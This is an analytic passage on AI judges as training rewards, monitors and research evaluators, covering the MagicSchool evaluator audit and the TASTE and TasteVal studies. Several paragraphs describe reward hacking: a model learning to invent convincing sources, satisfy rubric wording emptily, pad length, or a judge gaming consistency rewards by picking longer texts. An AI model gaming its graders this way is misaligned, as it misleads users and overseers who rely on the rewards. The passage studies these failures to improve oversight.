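If four answers deserve 5, 7, 7 and 9 but the judge scores each one point too high, the training signal is the same. If it scores them three points too high, the scale caps the scores at 8, 10, 10 and 10, and training reinforces the two middling answers as strongly as the best one. The order of the answers therefore matters more than the level of the scores, unless the scores bunch together. If all four answers get a 9, for example, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

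The main argument for preference rewards is that nobody has to list in advance what makes an answer good. But a verdict doesn't record why one answer won. If winners also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length.

Rubric rewards are easier to correct because a developer can see which criterion a model is exploiting and rewrite it. But a model can meet the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for example by mentioning a contract's notice period in a sentence that doesn't help the reader. Training may also erode any quality the rubric omits, because the model gets no reward for it.

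The legal study by Yang and colleagues shows how training on either reward could go wrong. A model trained on GPT-5.4's rubric totals could have learned to write slightly worse memos, because those totals slightly favored the intermediate texts over the excellent ones. The lawyers' pairwise preferences mostly followed length, so training on them could have led to longer memos.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts is a poor guide to its value as a reward, because training changes the texts. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary pairs, and its mistakes all involve answers with convincing but invented sources. A model trained on its verdicts gets a high reward whenever it invents a convincing source, so it learns to do this more often. Eventually the judge could be wrong about most of the model's answers. Pan and colleagues make the related point that reward models have to assess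 outputs less and less like those they learned from. People therefore need to keep checking the judge on the newest outputs during training.

For the same reason, studies that compare the two formats on fixed texts can't settle which gives the better reward. A fair experiment would train two copies of one model with the same judge, criteria and number of judge calls, using comparisons for one copy and scores for the other. People would then need to assess the results in both formats, because a single format might favor the copy trained with it.

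Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. We would expect this from a model that had learned to exploit a judge, but it is one commentator's impression and doesn't show what rewards OpenAI used.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

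Developers also use reinforcement learning to train judges. To reduce position bias, they can show the judge each pair in both orders and base the reward on both verdicts. The exact reward rule matters a lot. The table shows the average reward per pair for four hypothetical judges under three rules. The reward is 1 if the judge meets the rule and 0 otherwise, and the longer text is better in 60% of the pairs.

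| Judge | Right in one random order | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first text | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer text | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent noise | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A judge rewarded only for consistency can get the full reward by looking only at length or, if ties are allowed, by calling every pair a tie.

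Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders avoids this, but it requires pairs with a known better text. Under this rule, the judge that always picks the first text gets no reward. The accurate but noisy judge gets only slightly more than the length judge, because it gets no reward when noise makes it wrong in either order. If the noisy judge became steady and was right on the same 80% of pairs every time, its average reward would rise to 0.80.

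When the verdicts are used as rewards to train another model, the training program can ignore any pair whose verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. This keeps the order of the answers from affecting the reward, but it discards many close pairs and does not reduce length bias.

### Monitoring

A monitor checks a deployed system's outputs and flags those that need attention. There is usually no second output to compare each one with, and a harmful output doesn't become acceptable because another is worse. Monitoring therefore needs a score or a pass/fail verdict with a fixed cutoff.

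Setting the cutoff is hard because real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are real failures, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 real failures and 999 acceptable responses, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 8%. To raise precision to 50% while still catching 90% of failures, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 acceptable responses.

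*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, repaired 21 evaluators. Each uses a rubric to look for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error, and analysts use the reported failures to decide whether to change the product. A second AI judge reviewed 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them.

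The company made three changes:

- For most evaluators, the judge now assesses a response up to five times, and the evaluator flags it only if every run finds a failure. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost low.
- Each evaluator uses the model that worked best for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgments of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 handles most structural and mathematical checks.
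- Many of the rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response.

Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a judge could fail a response for containing three phrases of praise, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. The new rubric requires more than a count of phrases to fail a response.

Rohlfs and colleagues tested the evaluators on 2,482 invented cases covering the company's most popular products. A separate set of 570 cases contained severe failures that the evaluators should always catch. Each evaluator checks a case separately, so one case can get several flags.

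| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags for real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73% | 100% |

The improvement is very large. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier ones, so the first audit may have missed some real failures. Even if it had missed nine for each one it found, the original precision would have been only 6%.

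Precision varied by kind of failure. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses, which are easy to recognize. Only 13 of the 58 flags from the other 19 evaluators (22%) were right. The company chose the settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases may be lower.

The company made the changes together and didn't measure the effect of each, but repeated judging can't explain the whole drop in flagged cases. The evaluator for shallow responses originally flagged 54.7% of cases. If the only change had been to require five failing runs, it would still have flagged at least 4.9% (0.547⁵), and more if the runs tended to agree. It flagged 0.12% with the same judge model, so the new rubric must have made a large difference. The evaluator for reading level ran only once per response, and its rate fell from 11.3% to zero after changes to its model and rubric.

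Requiring unanimity also makes a judge miss more real failures. A judge that detects a failure in 90% of runs, independently each time, will detect it in all five runs only 59% of the time. The severe cases show that the evaluators still catch blatant failures, but not how many moderate ones they miss. Even for blatant failures, the smallest set had only 12 cases, so catching all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

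Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because other safeguards operate while students use the product, and the evaluators only help the company improve it later. They note that the unanimity rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. A monitor meant to stop dangerous outputs might instead flag a response if any run finds a failure, but the company would then need enough reviewers to handle the false alarms.

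A fixed cutoff also depends on the judge model staying the same. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the product's accuracy hadn't changed.

### Judging research without an answer key

Automating research requires models that can tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience assessed them. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

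The benchmark's correct answers come from these scores. A pair qualified if the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both assessments. Each proposal was limited to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy from the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. These scores matched the label 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. These figures depend heavily on the filtering, because researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question, at any level of confidence, matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time.

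Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, picked the labeled proposal in 60% of pairs. The others picked it in 41% to 59% of pairs, which guessing could also produce.

### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or better. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 50%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky, but both figures come from the same pairs.

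The same caution applies to scores below 50%. A model that guesses will get 45% or less about one time in six. A score has to fall to about 40% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

These figures understate the uncertainty because the pairs overlap, with four proposals appearing ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 was right 62% of the time and people about 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%.

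The wording of the task also affects the models' ranking. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to trust any of these models to choose between research proposals, and it can't show which is best.

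### Was comparison the wrong format?

Baig and colleagues also had the models score each proposal separately from 1 to 5, to two decimal places, with the same rubric the researchers had used. Fable 5 scored the right proposal higher in 58% of pairs, and chose it in 60% when it compared the proposals directly. This difference doesn't show that either format is better. If Fable 5's verdicts differed between the two formats on 30% of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points.

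The rubric may have mattered more than the format. In direct comparisons, Fable 5 was right 46% of the time without the rubric and 60% with it. Across five leading models, average accuracy rose from 47% to 55%. But this rubric gave only general guidance on research quality. A checklist for each research question, like those for the law exams, might give a different result, though it may not be possible to write one.

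The labels are also an imperfect test of comparison, because they come from separate scores. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions, and the researchers never had to compare them side by side.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the research question, which the rubric asked judges not to do. The models often did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question from five models raised their average accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

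Position bias was a problem for some models but not for Fable 5. Swapping the order of the two items changed its stated probability by an average of 4 points, no more than asking again in the same order did. Because its answers vary so little, a majority vote over many runs would probably not raise its accuracy much.

### Little time and little information

A more serious objection is that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models had only the text in their prompts and typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens before answering. A funder choosing a project that will take months would normally look up earlier work and question the applicant.

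The researchers' discussions support this objection. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would help with both. But in another 23%, the researchers disagreed about how the methods or future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More reading might not resolve those disagreements.

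The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because the held-out researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not. Bad labels can't easily explain the models' results, though, since Fable 5 agreed with the label only 64% of the time on the 63 pairs where most held-out judgments supported it.

Agreement with researchers is an uncertain measure of research judgment, because the researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed. Citations are an alternative, but they take time to accumulate and partly reflect how fashionable a topic is.

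*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models on experimental results, so it needs no judge. A model designs a series of experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent runs them. *TasteVal* then measures how much computing the model needs to match the best result of the human experts who tried the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

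This result doesn't contradict TASTE. In TasteVal, the model is given the problem and sees the outcome of each experiment before planning the next, while in TASTE it has to pick a promising project from written proposals. To bring the two closer, researchers could carry out both projects in a sample of pairs and check whether comparisons or scores better predicted the results. That would be expensive and would work only for projects whose success can be measured.
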